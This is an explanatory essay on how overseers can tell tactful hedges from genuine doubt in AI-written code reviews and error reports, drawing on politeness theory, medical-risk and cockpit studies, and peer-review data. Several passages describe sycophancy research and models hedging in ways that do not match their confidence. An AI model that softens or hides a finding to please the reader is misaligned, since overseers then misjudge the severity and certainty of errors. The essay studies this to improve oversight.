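# Separating politeness hedges from epistemic hedges in AI critiques and error reports

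## Hedges that express doubt and hedges that express tact

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "might", "perhaps" or "I think". Speakers use an epistemic hedge when they are unsure that the claim is true, and a politeness hedge when they want to spare the listener's feelings or standing, however sure they are of the claim. The difference matters because language models now review code, referee papers and check one another's answers. An overseer, the person or model that reads such a report and decides what to do, can use only its wording to tell which kind of hedge it contains.

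Suppose a loop in code under review reads one element past the end of a list because the programmer wrote `<=` instead of `<`. The reviewer can be sure or unsure of this error and can report it plainly or courteously, which gives four versions of the comment.

| | Plain | Courteous |
|---|---|---|
| **Sure** | "The loop on line 40 reads one element past the end of the list. Change `<=` to `<`." | "Thanks for the thorough tests. The loop on line 40 reads one element past the end of the list. Could you change `<=` to `<`?" |
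| **Unsure** | "The loop on line 40 may read one element past the end of the list. I put the chance at 60%, because I can't see whether `n` is the list's length or its last index. Check `n`." | "Thanks for the thorough tests. The loop on line 40 may read one element past the end of the list. I put the chance at 60%, because I can't see whether `n` is the list's length or its last index. Could you check?" |

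Within each row, the sentence that makes the claim is identical. The courtesy is in the thanks and the closing question around it, and "Could you change" softens the request without casting doubt on the bug. The doubt in the bottom row comes with a number and a reason, and would still be clear if every kind word were removed. A reviewer can therefore be courteous without sounding unsure. But a reviewer could also write "This might be a small issue, but perhaps the loop is worth another look?", and an overseer could not tell which row that came from.

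### Why criticism attracts softening

The most influential theory of polite speech is based on the idea of face, which Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, took from the sociologist Erving Goffman and divided in two. Positive face is the desire for others' approval, and negative face is the desire to act without being impeded. They built the theory on a close study of three unrelated languages: Tamil, English, and Tzeltal, a Mayan language spoken in Mexico. A code review can threaten both kinds of face. "Your loop is wrong" threatens the programmer's standing as a competent person, and "fix it" makes a claim on the programmer's time. Brown and Levinson call such a move a face-threatening act.

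A speaker considering a face-threatening act has five options, which Dimitrova-Galaczi illustrates in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness* with a request to wash the dishes. The same options apply to the loop finding and are listed here from most to least threatening.

| Option | The dishes | The loop |
|---|---|---|
| Say it baldly | "Wash the dishes." | "The loop overruns the list. Fix it." |
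| Positive politeness (build rapport) | "How about washing the dishes for us?" | "Great tests. Let's fix the overrun in the loop." |
| Negative politeness (avoid imposing) | "Could you do the dishes?" | "Sorry to trouble you, but the loop might overrun the list." |
| Hint | "I wonder if we have any clean dishes." | "I wonder what happens on the last element." |
| Stay silent | | |

Less direct politeness strategies do little harm in a request to wash the dishes, since everyone can see the sink, but they lose information in an error report. Rapport-building leaves the claim intact. Negative politeness can too, if it softens only the request ("could you change"), but when it softens the claim ("might overrun"), it uses the same words as doubt. A hint leaves the programmer to guess that there is a finding, and silence omits the finding altogether.

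The ladder therefore contains both tone shifts, which change the wording or warmth but not the conclusion, and verdict shifts, which change the conclusion. An overseer needs to distinguish the two. Omitting a finding counts as a verdict shift.

How far down the ladder a speaker goes depends, in Brown and Levinson's model, on the weight of the act, which is a sum of three terms:

$$W = D + P + R$$

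Here *D* is the social distance between speaker and hearer, *P* is the hearer's power over the speaker, and *R* is the size of the imposition. The sum does not include the probability that the claim is true, so a reader can learn about the relationship from a hedge chosen by this rule, but nothing about the bug. The rule is also awkward for reviewers because, if worse news counts as a larger imposition, they will soften their most serious findings the most.

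Critics, many of them working on Japanese and Chinese, object that the model treats politeness as a strategy that individuals calculate, when much of it follows from social convention. Dimitrova-Galaczi reports the linguist Yoshiko Matsumoto's example that a Japanese speaker cannot say even "Today is Saturday" without choosing among endings (*da*, *desu*, *degozaimasu*) that mark a relationship to the listener. The objection weakens the claim that the model is universal. The example also shows that a speaker can be polite without expressing doubt, since none of these endings makes the statement less certain.

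Face also matters in research on sycophancy, which in the narrow sense means shifting a judgement towards what the user wants to hear without a reason in the evidence. *ELEPHANT* (2025) uses a wider notion, "social sycophancy", which it defines as excessive preservation of the user's face, and it counts indirectness and avoiding conflict as well as agreement. A reviewer who reports every bug in a very roundabout way might be sycophantic under the wider definition, but not under the narrower one, provided the judgement that reaches the overseer is the one the evidence supports. The narrower definition suits error reports better because it doesn't count a change in tone as a corrupted verdict.

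### Confidence, severity and tone

An error report conveys at least three separate things. Stated confidence is how likely the reviewer says the error is to be real, in words or as a number. Severity is how much harm the error would do if it is real. Tone is how warm or blunt the wording is. Any combination can occur. A reviewer may be certain of an overrun in a throwaway script, where it hardly matters, or only half sure of one in a server that holds passwords, where it matters a great deal. The reviewer may report either one kindly or curtly.

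In "This might be a small issue", each hedge could express a judgement or tact. "Might" can express doubt or soften the criticism. "Small" can mean that the harm is slight, that the repair is slight (here it is one character), or that the reviewer does not want to alarm anyone. "Issue" is gentler than "bug", and the choice may reflect a judgement about the problem or only politeness.

When an overseer ranks findings, misreadings of likelihood and severity compound. In a made-up example, the overseer scores each finding by multiplying the chance of an error by its harm on a ten-point scale. If a reviewer is 95% sure of an error that rates 8, the finding should score 7.6. But if the reviewer writes that it "might be a small issue", the overseer may infer a 40% chance of an error that rates 2. The finding then scores 0.8 and drops far down the queue.

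Whether stated confidence is any good is a question of calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often such claims prove true. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, give the standard definition: among predictions made with confidence 0.45, 45 in 100 should turn out correct. A common summary, the expected calibration error, sorts *N* predictions into bins *B* by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

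$$\text{ECE} \approx \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Politeness can spoil this score even when the reviewer's judgement is excellent. If a reviewer privately rates each of 100 findings at 95%, and 95 of them are real, the private ratings are perfectly calibrated. But if the reviewer writes "might" on all of them to be polite, and the overseer reads "might" as 50%, the reports are off by 0.45.

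That "50%" is a simplification, because even a hedge that expresses only doubt conveys confidence imprecisely. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that a model's phrasing seemed to convey. For English phrases, the gap between the two bounds averaged about 23 percentage points, and readers still disagreed about where the range lay. Ulmer and colleagues report that in earlier studies of people, "possible" stood for anything from 17% to 89%, averaging 42%.

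### One vocabulary for both jobs

English speakers use words of doubt to be tactful because sounding unsure avoids imposing on the listener. "I think the loop overruns" presents the claim as one person's opinion, so the programmer can disagree without a confrontation. Wilamová (2005), in *On the function of hedging devices in negatively polite discourse*, examines this habit in dialogue from two novels by David Lodge. In one exchange, an elderly professor asks a young assistant whether he is interested in prosody, and he answers, "Yes, I suppose I am." He can hardly doubt his own interests, so "I suppose" expresses deference here, though someone who lacked information would write the same words.

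Wilamová counted 98 hedging devices in two comic novels. Of these, 32 belong to two groups that work by sounding subjective or hesitant, with phrases such as "I think", "I don't know" and "sort of". The largest single group, with 28, contains tags such as "if you like" and "if you'll pardon the expression", which soften a remark without casting doubt on it. The novels are weak evidence of how often real colleagues use either kind of hedge, but they do show that English has many ways to be tactful without pretending to doubt, such as saying "I'm afraid the loop overruns the list".

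Listeners still have good reason to hear doubt in a hedge. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (Paige, Soubki and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which people described pictures or answered trivia questions. Phrases such as "I think it was a mug" reflected the speaker's own uncertainty, and listeners picked this up. But these speakers weren't criticizing anyone. In a criticism, the same phrase may also come from tact, and the sentence alone may not show why the speaker hedged. Stress helps in speech, where "I *think* he'll win?" sounds doubtful and "*I* think he'll win!" does not, but a written review lacks that cue.

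Under some guidance for language models, a single phrase has to express both doubt and tact. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) contains a scoring guide for judging how open a reply is to the other person's view. It awards up to four points for hedges such as "I think", "it seems" and "might", on the grounds that they reduce the other person's urge to argue, which is a social purpose. But "empty filler with no real limit on certainty" earns no credit, so the hedge must also express a genuine reservation. A reviewer who is certain about the loop has none, and could earn these points only by feigning one. The guide scores agreement and common ground separately, and there the reviewer could be gracious without weakening the claim.

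### Reading a colleague and reading a model

An overseer can often work out why a human reviewer hedged. Ulmer and colleagues list the main reasons, besides doubt, that people hedge. Speakers hedge more to someone of higher status, such as a manager, teacher or parent, and more when the consequences are serious. Listeners partly allow for this by reading "possible" as more likely when the outcome is worse. Speakers also hedge to protect themselves, which is neither doubt nor kindness. They want to limit their accountability, because a confident speaker who turns out to be wrong loses more credibility than a cautious one.

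An overseer has clues to what a colleague's hedges mean. The overseer knows who reports to whom. Individuals also tend to use the same words for the same degree of confidence, so after a few months of working together, the overseer learns how confident a particular colleague is when they say "probably". The overseer can also ask the colleague directly.

Most of those clues are missing when the reviewer is a language model. Ulmer and colleagues argue that users can assess the response but not the reasoning process or the communicative intent behind it. A model has no manager to fear and no reputation to protect in the ordinary sense, but it can still hedge like people who had both, because it learned from their text. There may be no good answer to what a model "meant" by a hedge.

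One can distinguish doubt from tact by checking what a hedge varies with. A hedge works as an epistemic hedge if it comes and goes with the evidence in the code or with measurable proxies for the model's uncertainty, such as the probability it assigns to an answer or how often it repeats that answer when asked again. If the hedge instead depends on who the listener is while the evidence stays fixed, it works as a politeness hedge.

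Ulmer and colleagues ran a similar test. They put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and changed only the relationship described in the prompt. In a neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty in words, in numbers, or not at all. When the prompt cast the model as a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed it, often in both forms. Calibration also varied widely between roles. The prompts were theatrical (one told the model to play an employee trying to impress the boss), the models are now old, and answering trivia differs from reviewing code. Still, the result shows that changing the relationship described in a prompt can change the doubt a model expresses about the same questions.

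Some model hedges may express neither doubt about the evidence nor tact toward the reader. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, distinguishes genuine epistemic markers, which tie a claim to some basis or limit ("some studies suggest"), from "performed hesitancy", which sounds uncertain but does not. Across 225 argumentative essays, performed hesitancy was about twice as dense in model-written text as in human text. The prompts may explain part of that gap, because they told the models to "engage honestly with uncertainty" and the human essayists had no such instruction. Terranova and colleagues also note that models' hedges do not reliably match their internal confidence.

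Overusing hedges makes them harder to interpret, even when they do mean something. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) compared how people and models give feedback on performances such as a presentation. The models relied on negative politeness, which uses hedging and distancing, even when the feedback was positive and people would have built rapport. Their example of a problematic hedge is "I am somewhat concerned that this approach might not be optimal." This is a warning from a colleague who seldom talks that way, but when a model talks that way about good work too, a user cannot tell whether it signals a real objection or a habit of phrasing.

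## How people read softened bad news

Listeners can misread a hedged criticism in two ways. They over-read it when the speaker is unsure but they take the hedge for tact, which leaves them more convinced of the problem than the speaker is. They under-read it when the speaker is sure, or at least worried, but they hear little worth acting on. Psychologists have mostly studied over-reading, using imaginary doctors and patients, while the best-known evidence of under-reading comes from aircraft cockpits. All of this research involved human speakers, and readers may treat an AI model's hedges differently.

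### Hearing tact in a doctor's "possibly"

When a doctor says that patients will "possibly" develop an illness, patients judge the illness more likely the more severe it is. Psychologists call this the severity bias. Weber and Hilton (1990) described it and suggested that severe outcomes draw attention to high probabilities, which they called a worry effect. In *Tactful or Doubtful?*, Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) instead proposed that bad news threatens the patient's face, and that worse news threatens it more. On this account, patients expect the doctor to soften the news, so they raise their estimate of the probability to compensate.

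To test this, they asked 810 French adults to imagine their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and separately, from deafness. Insomnia and deafness were about equally common in France. Participants rated how well each percentage from 10 to 100 matched what the doctor thought, and the researchers averaged the best-matching percentages. Participants then said whether the doctor had used the word because he was unsure or to break the news tactfully.

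| What the listener heard | "Possible" insomnia | "Possible" deafness |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 57% (669 people) | 55% (324 people) |
| Tact | 71% (141 people) | 74% (486 people) |
| Everyone | 59% | 67% |

The bottom row is the severity bias, a gap of eight percentage points. The rows above it account for nearly all of that gap. People who heard doubt gave about the same figure for both conditions, and so, roughly, did people who heard tact. What changed was how many people were in each group, since 60% heard tact about deafness and only 17% about insomnia. If *q* is the share of listeners who hear tact, the average reading is

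$$\text{reading} = q \times \text{tact reading} + (1-q) \times \text{doubt reading}$$

For deafness, this gives an average of 0.60 × 74 + 0.40 × 55, or about 66%. If only 17% of people had taken the wording about deafness as tact, the average would have been about 58%, and the bias would have disappeared.

The worry effect fits these results less well. If severe outcomes directly inflated people's estimates, they should have done so even among people who heard doubt both times. But those 295 people gave average estimates of 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness.

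The study tested only one word and one pair of illnesses. The question about the doctor's motive came last, so some people who had already given a high number may have chosen tact to explain it. Bonnefon and Villejoubert also dropped 131 people who thought insomnia was worse news than deafness. Excluding them makes sense in a test of how severity affects a listener, but the eight-point gap therefore describes only people who agreed about which news was worse.

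*Communicating Likelihood and Managing Face* (Bonnefon and Villejoubert, 2005) describes an experiment relevant to error reports, because some of its test sentences were criticisms. In it, 112 business students in Leeds read sentences containing either "possibly" or "probably". Some were neutral, such as a forecast of a snowstorm in Scotland. Others threatened the listener's face, such as "You have probably made a big mistake." The median probability students assigned to "possibly" was 55% in the neutral sentences and 74% in the threatening ones. For "probably", it rose from 66% to 85%. All the threatening sentences were about "you" and none of the neutral ones were, so being addressed directly may explain part of the difference. Still, if readers treat code review in the same way, "you've probably got an off-by-one error here" will sound more certain than "it will probably snow".

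### Whether speakers soften as much as listeners suppose

This doesn't prove that listeners are wrong. The imaginary doctor had no stated belief, so a patient who heard tact may have understood him correctly. Tact is also a reasonable guess. Bonnefon and Villejoubert cite a count of American English speech in which speakers used 39% of probability terms to manage face. To find out whether listeners over-correct, researchers need to know how speakers use these terms.

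In *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, Sirota and Juanchich (2015) asked 132 American adults to imagine telling a friend about a risk. In one scenario, the friend has bought a used car that the participant thinks has a 50% chance of breaking down soon. In the other, the friend has put all his savings into stocks that have a 50% chance of losing their value. Participants chose one of seven phrases to describe the risk to the friend, ranging from "a very small probability" through "evenly probable" to "quite probable". They then said whether they had chosen it to communicate the probability they had in mind, to be tactful, or to be cautious in case they were wrong.

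| Speaker's stated aim | Understated the risk | Chose "evenly probable" | Overstated the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| To inform (136 answers) | 10% | 56% | 35% |
| To be tactful (69 answers) | 39% | 29% | 32% |
| To be cautious (41 answers) | 44% | 20% | 37% |

These results support both of the politeness account's claims about speakers. People chose tact or caution as their aim about 42% of the time without being prompted. Those who did were about four times as likely to understate the risk as those who only wanted to inform.

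The account does less well on the size and direction of the effect. About a third of the tactful speakers overstated the risk, which is almost the same proportion as among the informative ones. Sirota and Juanchich also asked each participant what number each phrase conveyed, and used those numbers to compare the groups. Within each scenario, tactful and cautious speakers averaged 7 to 13 points lower than informative speakers, but two of the four differences were not statistically significant. (Both kinds of aim had a significant effect once the researchers combined the scenarios.)

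The informative speakers were inaccurate too. When the true figure was 50%, they averaged 59% and 56% in the two scenarios, while the tactful speakers averaged about 52% and 44%. So on average, tactful speakers were about as close to the truth as people who said they were just passing on the number. A friend who noticed the tact and added 15 or 20 points, as the French participants in effect did for the doctor, would have ended up further from the truth.

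That comparison is rough, because the two studies used different phrases, languages and kinds of news. Both studies also have the weakness of asking about motives last, and the American one tested only speakers who were 50% sure. Someone who is 95% sure has much more room to understate, as does a reviewer who is certain about a bug but writes "might".

Listeners may also get the motive wrong. Sirota and Juanchich compared their results with an earlier study, in which listeners who heard similar bad news thought speakers were mainly protecting themselves against blame. The speakers in the new study mostly said they wanted to inform. The results may differ because the listeners were judging experts, while the speakers were imagining a chat with a friend. People may also describe their own motives more kindly than others would.

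Bonnefon, Feeney and De Neys argued in 2011 that this kind of confusion is most dangerous when the stakes are high. *The Perils of Polite Misunderstandings*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of their article, attributes the danger to two effects that occur together. People soften sensitive information the most, so the most important messages are also the most ambiguous. Listeners who have to consider whether the speaker is being polite must also think harder, yet end up less certain of what the speaker meant, and a pilot in an emergency has little attention to spare for this.

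One remedy discussed in the research is for organisations to train people to be more assertive, as some airlines do, though it was unclear whether the training worked. Another is to train listeners to treat a polite tone of voice as a warning sign. This would be hard to apply to a written error report, which has no tone of voice.

### Hints in the cockpit

A listener who over-reads a softened warning is at least alarmed. Aviation researchers worry about the opposite case, in which a junior officer mentions a problem gently and the captain carries on.

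Goguen, Linde and Murphy (1986), in *Crew Communications as a Factor in Aviation Accidents*, studied the cockpit transcripts of eight airline accidents for NASA. They scored each remark for mitigation, or language that softens possible offence. "Close the window" is direct, "Would you close the window?" is mitigated, and "Please, would you mind closing the window?" is highly mitigated. "Listen, close that damn window right now" is aggravated, meaning harsher than direct. Six airline professionals rated a sample of remarks and agreed with the researchers about 80% of the time.

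Crew members softened their requests more when speaking to a superior, and less once the whole crew had recognised an emergency. New topics that nobody else took up had, on average, been raised in more softened language than those that started a discussion (p = 0.006). Suggestions that needed the captain's approval and didn't get it were also more softened, on average, than those the captain approved (p = 0.008, from 62 suggestions).

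The study can't establish whether the soft wording caused the failures. Officers may soften the suggestions they are least sure of, or those they expect the captain to dislike, and such suggestions might fail however they were worded. All eight flights ended in accidents, and the researchers chose them partly because crew coordination had visibly broken down. Without safe flights for comparison, nobody can tell whether equally soft remarks usually work. The scale also doesn't distinguish softened requests ("would you") from softened claims ("might").

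In *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, Fischer and Orasanu (1999) avoided some of these difficulties by giving every pilot the same situations. They asked 157 male pilots from three US airlines to write down exactly what they would say in eight incidents. In one, the other pilot is flying towards a storm that shows on the weather radar. Captains mostly gave commands, such as "Turn 30° right." First officers mostly hinted, with remarks such as "That return at 25 miles looks mean."

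Greater risk made both captains and first officers more direct, but first officers were still less direct than captains. Commands rose from 47% of captains' requests in low-risk incidents to 63% in high-risk ones. Statements about what the crew needed to do rose from 4% to 16% of first officers' requests, but hints remained their most common choice. The difference between captains and first officers was smaller among European pilots. In a comparison of American men and women, rank mattered but gender did not.

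Pilots were not consistently less direct about more embarrassing mistakes, although politeness theory predicts that they would be. Captains used both more hints and more commands for such mistakes. As mistakes became more embarrassing, first officers became more direct when the risk was low but less direct when it was high, which is worse for safety than the reverse would be.

Fischer and Orasanu asked 63 pilots to rate how well each kind of remark would work on them. Captains rated first officers' hints as more effective than first officers' commands. But the researchers had defined an effective remark partly as one that maintained "a positive crew climate", which put commands at a disadvantage. The captains had also just read a description of the problem, and a hint works well on someone who already knows what it is about. In flight, the first officer may need the hint to tell the captain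 that there is a problem.

Pilots of both ranks gave high ratings to remarks like "I think we need to deviate right about now," which opens with a hedge but also says what the crew should do. They judged remarks that included a reason to be more effective and no less direct. A warning that states the action and the reason can therefore still be effective when it opens with "I think."

The fuel warnings before a United Airlines crash near Portland in 1978 contained little hedging but left out the conclusion that the captain should land. *Group Interaction in the Cockpit*, by Krifka, Martens and Schwarz, quotes some of them. When the captain planned on another fifteen minutes in the air, the flight engineer answered that this would "really run us low on fuel here". Later, with the tanks almost empty, the engineer reported, "Not very much more fuel." The engines stopped five minutes after that.

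The crash of Air Florida Flight 90 in Washington in January 1982 is a better example of a warning that expressed doubt. The Boeing 737 took off in heavy snow with ice on its wings. Ice had probably also blocked the probes that fed its thrust gauges, so the engines were producing much less power than the gauges showed. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Boeing 737-200* gives the timing of the cockpit remarks. Early in the takeoff run, the first officer, who was at the controls, asked, "That don't seem right, does it?" Seven seconds later he said that it was not right. The captain answered, "Yes it is, there is eighty," meaning their speed in knots. The first officer disagreed again, then said "maybe it is", and finally, "I don't know." Less than a minute later the aircraft hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River, and 78 people died.

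The National Transportation Safety Board criticised both men in its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1982). It found that the first officer had "clearly expressed" his doubt, and that the captain's failure to respond was a direct cause of the accident. It also judged that the first officer's comments "were not assertive", and that more assertive ones might have prompted the captain to act. The board calculated that the aircraft could have stopped from 80 knots in less than 2,000 feet, even on an extremely slippery runway.

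The first officer may simply have been unsure, although people often tell this as a story about politeness. His gauges gave false readings and he had little experience of flying jets in snow, so "maybe it is" could have been an honest expression of doubt. If so, the captain's mistake was to continue when that doubt was reason enough to stop. The board's general view was that a crew that notices something wrong during takeoff should stop first and work out the cause afterwards.

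The cockpit evidence does not show that courtesy itself is harmful. Krifka and colleagues analysed five simulated airline flights and counted polite expressions, such as "please" and "thank you", separately from hedges. Crews that expert raters had judged to be good used slightly more polite expressions, and poor crews gave more commands. When the workload rose, good crews became less polite, while poor crews became more polite and hedged more. The researchers note that five crews are too few for statistical significance, but the pattern is what one would expect if courtesy does not harm an otherwise clear message.

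### Kind words about rejected papers

Peer review offers a much larger body of criticism, and because reviewers score each paper as well as commenting on it, the scores and comments can be compared. In *Decoupling Scores and Text*, Wen (2026) collected the reviews of about 30,000 papers submitted between 2021 and 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and compared how well the ratings and the text predicted acceptance.

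The best method using ratings predicted the decision correctly 91% of the time. Simply accepting every paper with an average rating above 5.8 out of 10 was right 90.65% of the time. The best result from text was 81%, when the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro read only the sections on weaknesses. Rejecting every paper would have scored about 68%. Wen attributes the gap between ratings and text to politeness. Positive words outnumbered negative ones even in reviews of rejected papers, which Wen argues hides the verdict from authors and gives them false hope.

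The ten-point gap overstates how much the text conceals, because the two figures come from different predictors as well as different inputs. A small neural network trained on past decisions reached 91%, while a general language model with no such training reached 81%. Wen also gave the ratings alone to four language models, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Model | From ratings | Best result from text | Gap in points |
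|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 76% | 78% | −2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 78% | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 81% | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 78% | 8 |

Using each model's best text result slightly favors the text. If all four models read the same part of the review, the average gap is between five and eight points, depending on the part. The language models' scores are also all whole percentages, unlike those of the other methods, which suggests that Wen tested them on a much smaller sample. With 100 papers, a three-point gap could easily be due to chance.

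Some of the remaining gap arises because the people who decide which papers to accept see the ratings and partly follow them. Ratings would therefore predict decisions well even if every comment were perfectly frank. A better test of politeness would be whether a reader can recover a reviewer's rating from that reviewer's text, since this doesn't involve the committee's decision.

Positive words are also a poor measure of softening. A reviewer might write, "The paper is clear, original and well motivated, but the main theorem is false." This sentence contains more praise than criticism, but its verdict is clear and unhedged. The praise may be sincere, and ICLR reviews have a section for strengths, so even a bad paper will get some. Counting sentiment words can't show whether reviewers wrote "the theorem may be false" when they were sure that it was.

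Wen's own analysis of the hardest cases suggests another explanation. These were rejected papers with an average rating of about 5.6, close to the threshold, and they typically had several fairly high ratings and one or two very low ones. If most reviewers liked a paper and one found a serious flaw, the comments would be mostly positive because most of the reviewers meant it. (The paper is inconsistent about what counts as a hard case. It describes them in one place as papers that the ratings failed to predict, and in another as rejected papers that the text-based models wrongly accepted.)

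The study supports the more modest conclusion that someone who reads only the comments can easily miss the decisive objection to a paper because it is surrounded by praise. An overseer could miss the most important finding in a long, friendly code review for the same reason, even if the reviewer stated it without hedging.

### What decides which error occurs

None of these studies measured both what a speaker believed and what a listener took the same words to mean, so they can't show how often each error occurs. As a rough illustration, suppose overseers read "this is possibly a bug" the way listeners in the French study read "possible" deafness, as 55% likely if they hear doubt and 74% likely if they hear tact. Suppose also that two reviewers write this sentence, one who is 50% sure and means to express doubt, and another who is 95% sure and means to be tactful.

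| | Overseer hears doubt (55%) | Overseer hears tact (74%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer is 50% sure** | 5 points too high | 24 points too high |
| **Reviewer is 95% sure** | 40 points too low | 21 points too low |

Over-reading occurs when the overseer assumes tact that isn't there, and the worst under-reading occurs when the overseer misses real tact. The bottom right cell also shows an error. An overseer who correctly recognises the tact still falls 21 points short, because the overseer knows that the reviewer has softened the claim but not by how much.

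Severity is the best-documented influence on whether a listener hears a hedge as tact or as uncertainty. The worse the news, the more likely people are to hear tact, and so to read more into the hedge than the speaker meant. The listener's own honesty also matters. In *Politeness and Honesty Contribute Additively to the Interpretation of Scalar Expressions*, Feeney and Bonnefon (2012) told students about an author whose publisher says that she will receive lower royalties or lose her advance. Strictly, "or" allows for both, but people often take it to mean one or the other and not both. Students were less willing to rule out both when the news was bad than when a similar sentence promised rewards, as if they suspected the publisher of holding something back. Students who rated themselves as more honest were readier to rule out both, whether the news was good or bad. Feeney and Bonnefon suggest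 that honest people expect others to be as forthright as they are. Both effects were modest, but they appeared again in a second group of students. A frank overseer may therefore be more likely to take a tactful reviewer's "might" at face value.

Judging by severity alone, we would expect captains to over-read their first officers, since few messages are graver than a warning about a crash. One difference is that the patient in the French study had no opinion about the diagnosis, whereas a captain usually has one about the flight. In their 2005 paper, Bonnefon and Villejoubert discussed how a subordinate who is certain that a superior has made a mistake will hedge the correction to avoid being rude. A superior who doesn't realise this takes the hedge for real doubt and sees no reason to reconsider. They suggested, but did not test, that leaders whose staff always correct them gently will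 become overconfident. The same could happen to a programmer who is sure that the code works and reads that the loop "might" overrun.

The wording also limits what a listener can do. "You will possibly go deaf" states the outcome, so the listener only has to judge how likely it is. "That return at 25 miles looks mean" leaves the captain to work out both the danger and the remedy, perhaps while busy with something else. The captains who rated hints highly had a description of the problem in front of them and time to think about it.

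The severity studies measure the probabilities people estimate, while the accident reports record what people did. Someone can believe a warning more than the speaker does and still not act on it, or judge the speaker's doubt correctly and act too late. The Air Florida captain might have taken "that don't seem right, does it?" to mean a 30% chance of a fault. That could have been a fair reading, but at 80 knots, with room to stop, a 30% chance was reason enough to abandon the takeoff.

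## Why language models soften criticism

Language models first learn to soften criticism from human text. Developers then train them on human ratings, which can strengthen some softening habits and weaken others. Some developers also train their models to sound warm. Experiments on these influences mostly use poems, trivia and medical questions rather than error reports, so they provide only indirect evidence about code review.

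### A speaker with three goals

Brown and Levinson's theory explains why people soften criticism, but it doesn't predict which words they will choose. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, proposed a formula that does. In their running example, Bob has recited a poem and asks Ann how it was. Ann has a definite opinion, on a scale from zero to three hearts, and Bob has no idea. She wants to inform him, to make him feel good, and to come across well herself. She gives each possible remark *w* about a poem of quality *s* a score:

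$$U(w; s) = \omega_{\text{inf}} \ln P(s \mid w) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\, \mathbb{E}[V \mid w] + \omega_{\text{pres}} \ln P(\phi \mid w) - C(w)$$

Each ω is the weight that Ann puts on one goal. *P(s | w)* is the probability that Bob would assign to the true rating after hearing the remark, so the first term rewards accuracy. *E[V | w]* is the number of hearts he would then expect the poem to deserve, so the second term rewards good news, whether or not it is true. In the third term, *φ* is the mix of honesty and kindness that Ann wants Bob to see in her, and the term rewards remarks that would lead him to see it. *C(w)* is a penalty that rises with the length of the remark.

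Yoon and colleagues estimated that people trying to be both informative and kind put weights of 0.36 on informing, 0.11 on kindness and 0.54 on self-presentation. The example below applies those weights to a case where the poem deserves no hearts. Bob's reactions are invented, and the example omits the penalty for longer remarks.

| Ann's remark | Bob's probability for zero hearts | Hearts Bob expects | Probability that Bob sees the intended mix | Score |
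|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.10 | −1.30 |
| "It wasn't terrible" | 0.20 | 1.3 | 0.50 | −0.81 |
| "It was amazing" | 0.10 | 2.3 | 0.10 | −1.82 |

The middle score, for instance, is 0.36 × ln 0.20 + 0.11 × 1.3 + 0.54 × ln 0.50, or −0.58 + 0.14 − 0.37. It is the highest of the three, so Ann will most often say "It wasn't terrible." Without the self-presentation term, the scores would be −0.06, −0.44 and −0.58, and "It was terrible" would score highest. In this example, Ann is vague mainly because she wants to look both honest and kind, since wanting to spare Bob's feelings would not have been enough by itself.

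Ann is sure what she thinks of the poem. When she tells Bob "It wasn't terrible," she leaves him less sure of her opinion than she is, entirely because of her social goals. The formula therefore describes a pure politeness hedge.

To test it, Yoon and colleagues asked 202 Americans what Ann would say in 12 situations. Each description gave her true rating of the performance and said whether she wanted to be informative, kind or both. Participants built her reply from "It was" or "It wasn't" and one of four words: "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". When the performance was bad, they chose more negations, such as "It wasn't terrible", if Ann had both goals than if she had only one.

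The full formula accounted for 97% of the variation in their choices. Without kindness the figure was 96%, and without self-presentation it was 92%, so by that measure the extra terms add little. But only the full version reproduced the strong preference for "wasn't terrible" and "wasn't bad" about the worst performances, and a statistical comparison that penalises complexity favoured it by a factor of at least 50,000. Self-presentation had the largest weight in every condition. Even when Ann's only stated goal was to inform, its weight was 0.62, while kindness fell to 0.02.

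These were guesses about an imaginary speaker with eight possible replies, and real reviewers have many more. Under the formula, a remark is also kind if it makes Bob think well of the poem now. Yoon and colleagues note that a version that counted later effects could explain why being informative is often kind. That version would suit code review better, since a programmer reassured about a broken loop will feel worse when it fails in use. Self-presentation can also make criticism harsher. In the model, a speaker who wants to look informative is more negative than one who simply wants to inform, so a reviewer eager to seem rigorous might overstate a fault.

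People may not weigh their goals each time they speak. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* describes a model in which speakers combine their own payoff with what their community expects. Convention seems a more natural explanation than goals for why a language model softens criticism, because the model can copy people's wording without having their reasons for it.

### Hedging when the news is good

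Zhao and Hawkins gave the same situations to 11 language models. The larger ones mostly chose as people do, including "wasn't terrible" for the worst performances when the goal was to be both informative and kind. When the only goal was to inform, people often chose "was bad", but these models sometimes kept the softer wording.

The researchers then removed the menu and let 156 people and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) write their own replies, 624 from the people and 624 from the models. Both built more rapport as the rating rose, but the models kept using distancing language, such as hedges and apologies, that people tended to drop. The difference was noticeable when the goal was to inform and the performance deserved two or three hearts, which is when hedges are least needed.

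The instructions stated the speaker's opinion, so a model that hedged about a three-heart performance could not have been expressing doubt about the rating. This makes the experiment a cleaner test of politeness hedging than most real reviews. However, it groups hedges with apologies and other indirect phrasings, so it does not count them directly. The replies were also difficult to label. Two language models labelled them first and chose exactly the same set of labels only 39.8% of the time. Each matched the researchers' corrected labels in little more than a third of cases, so the result depends heavily on those corrections.

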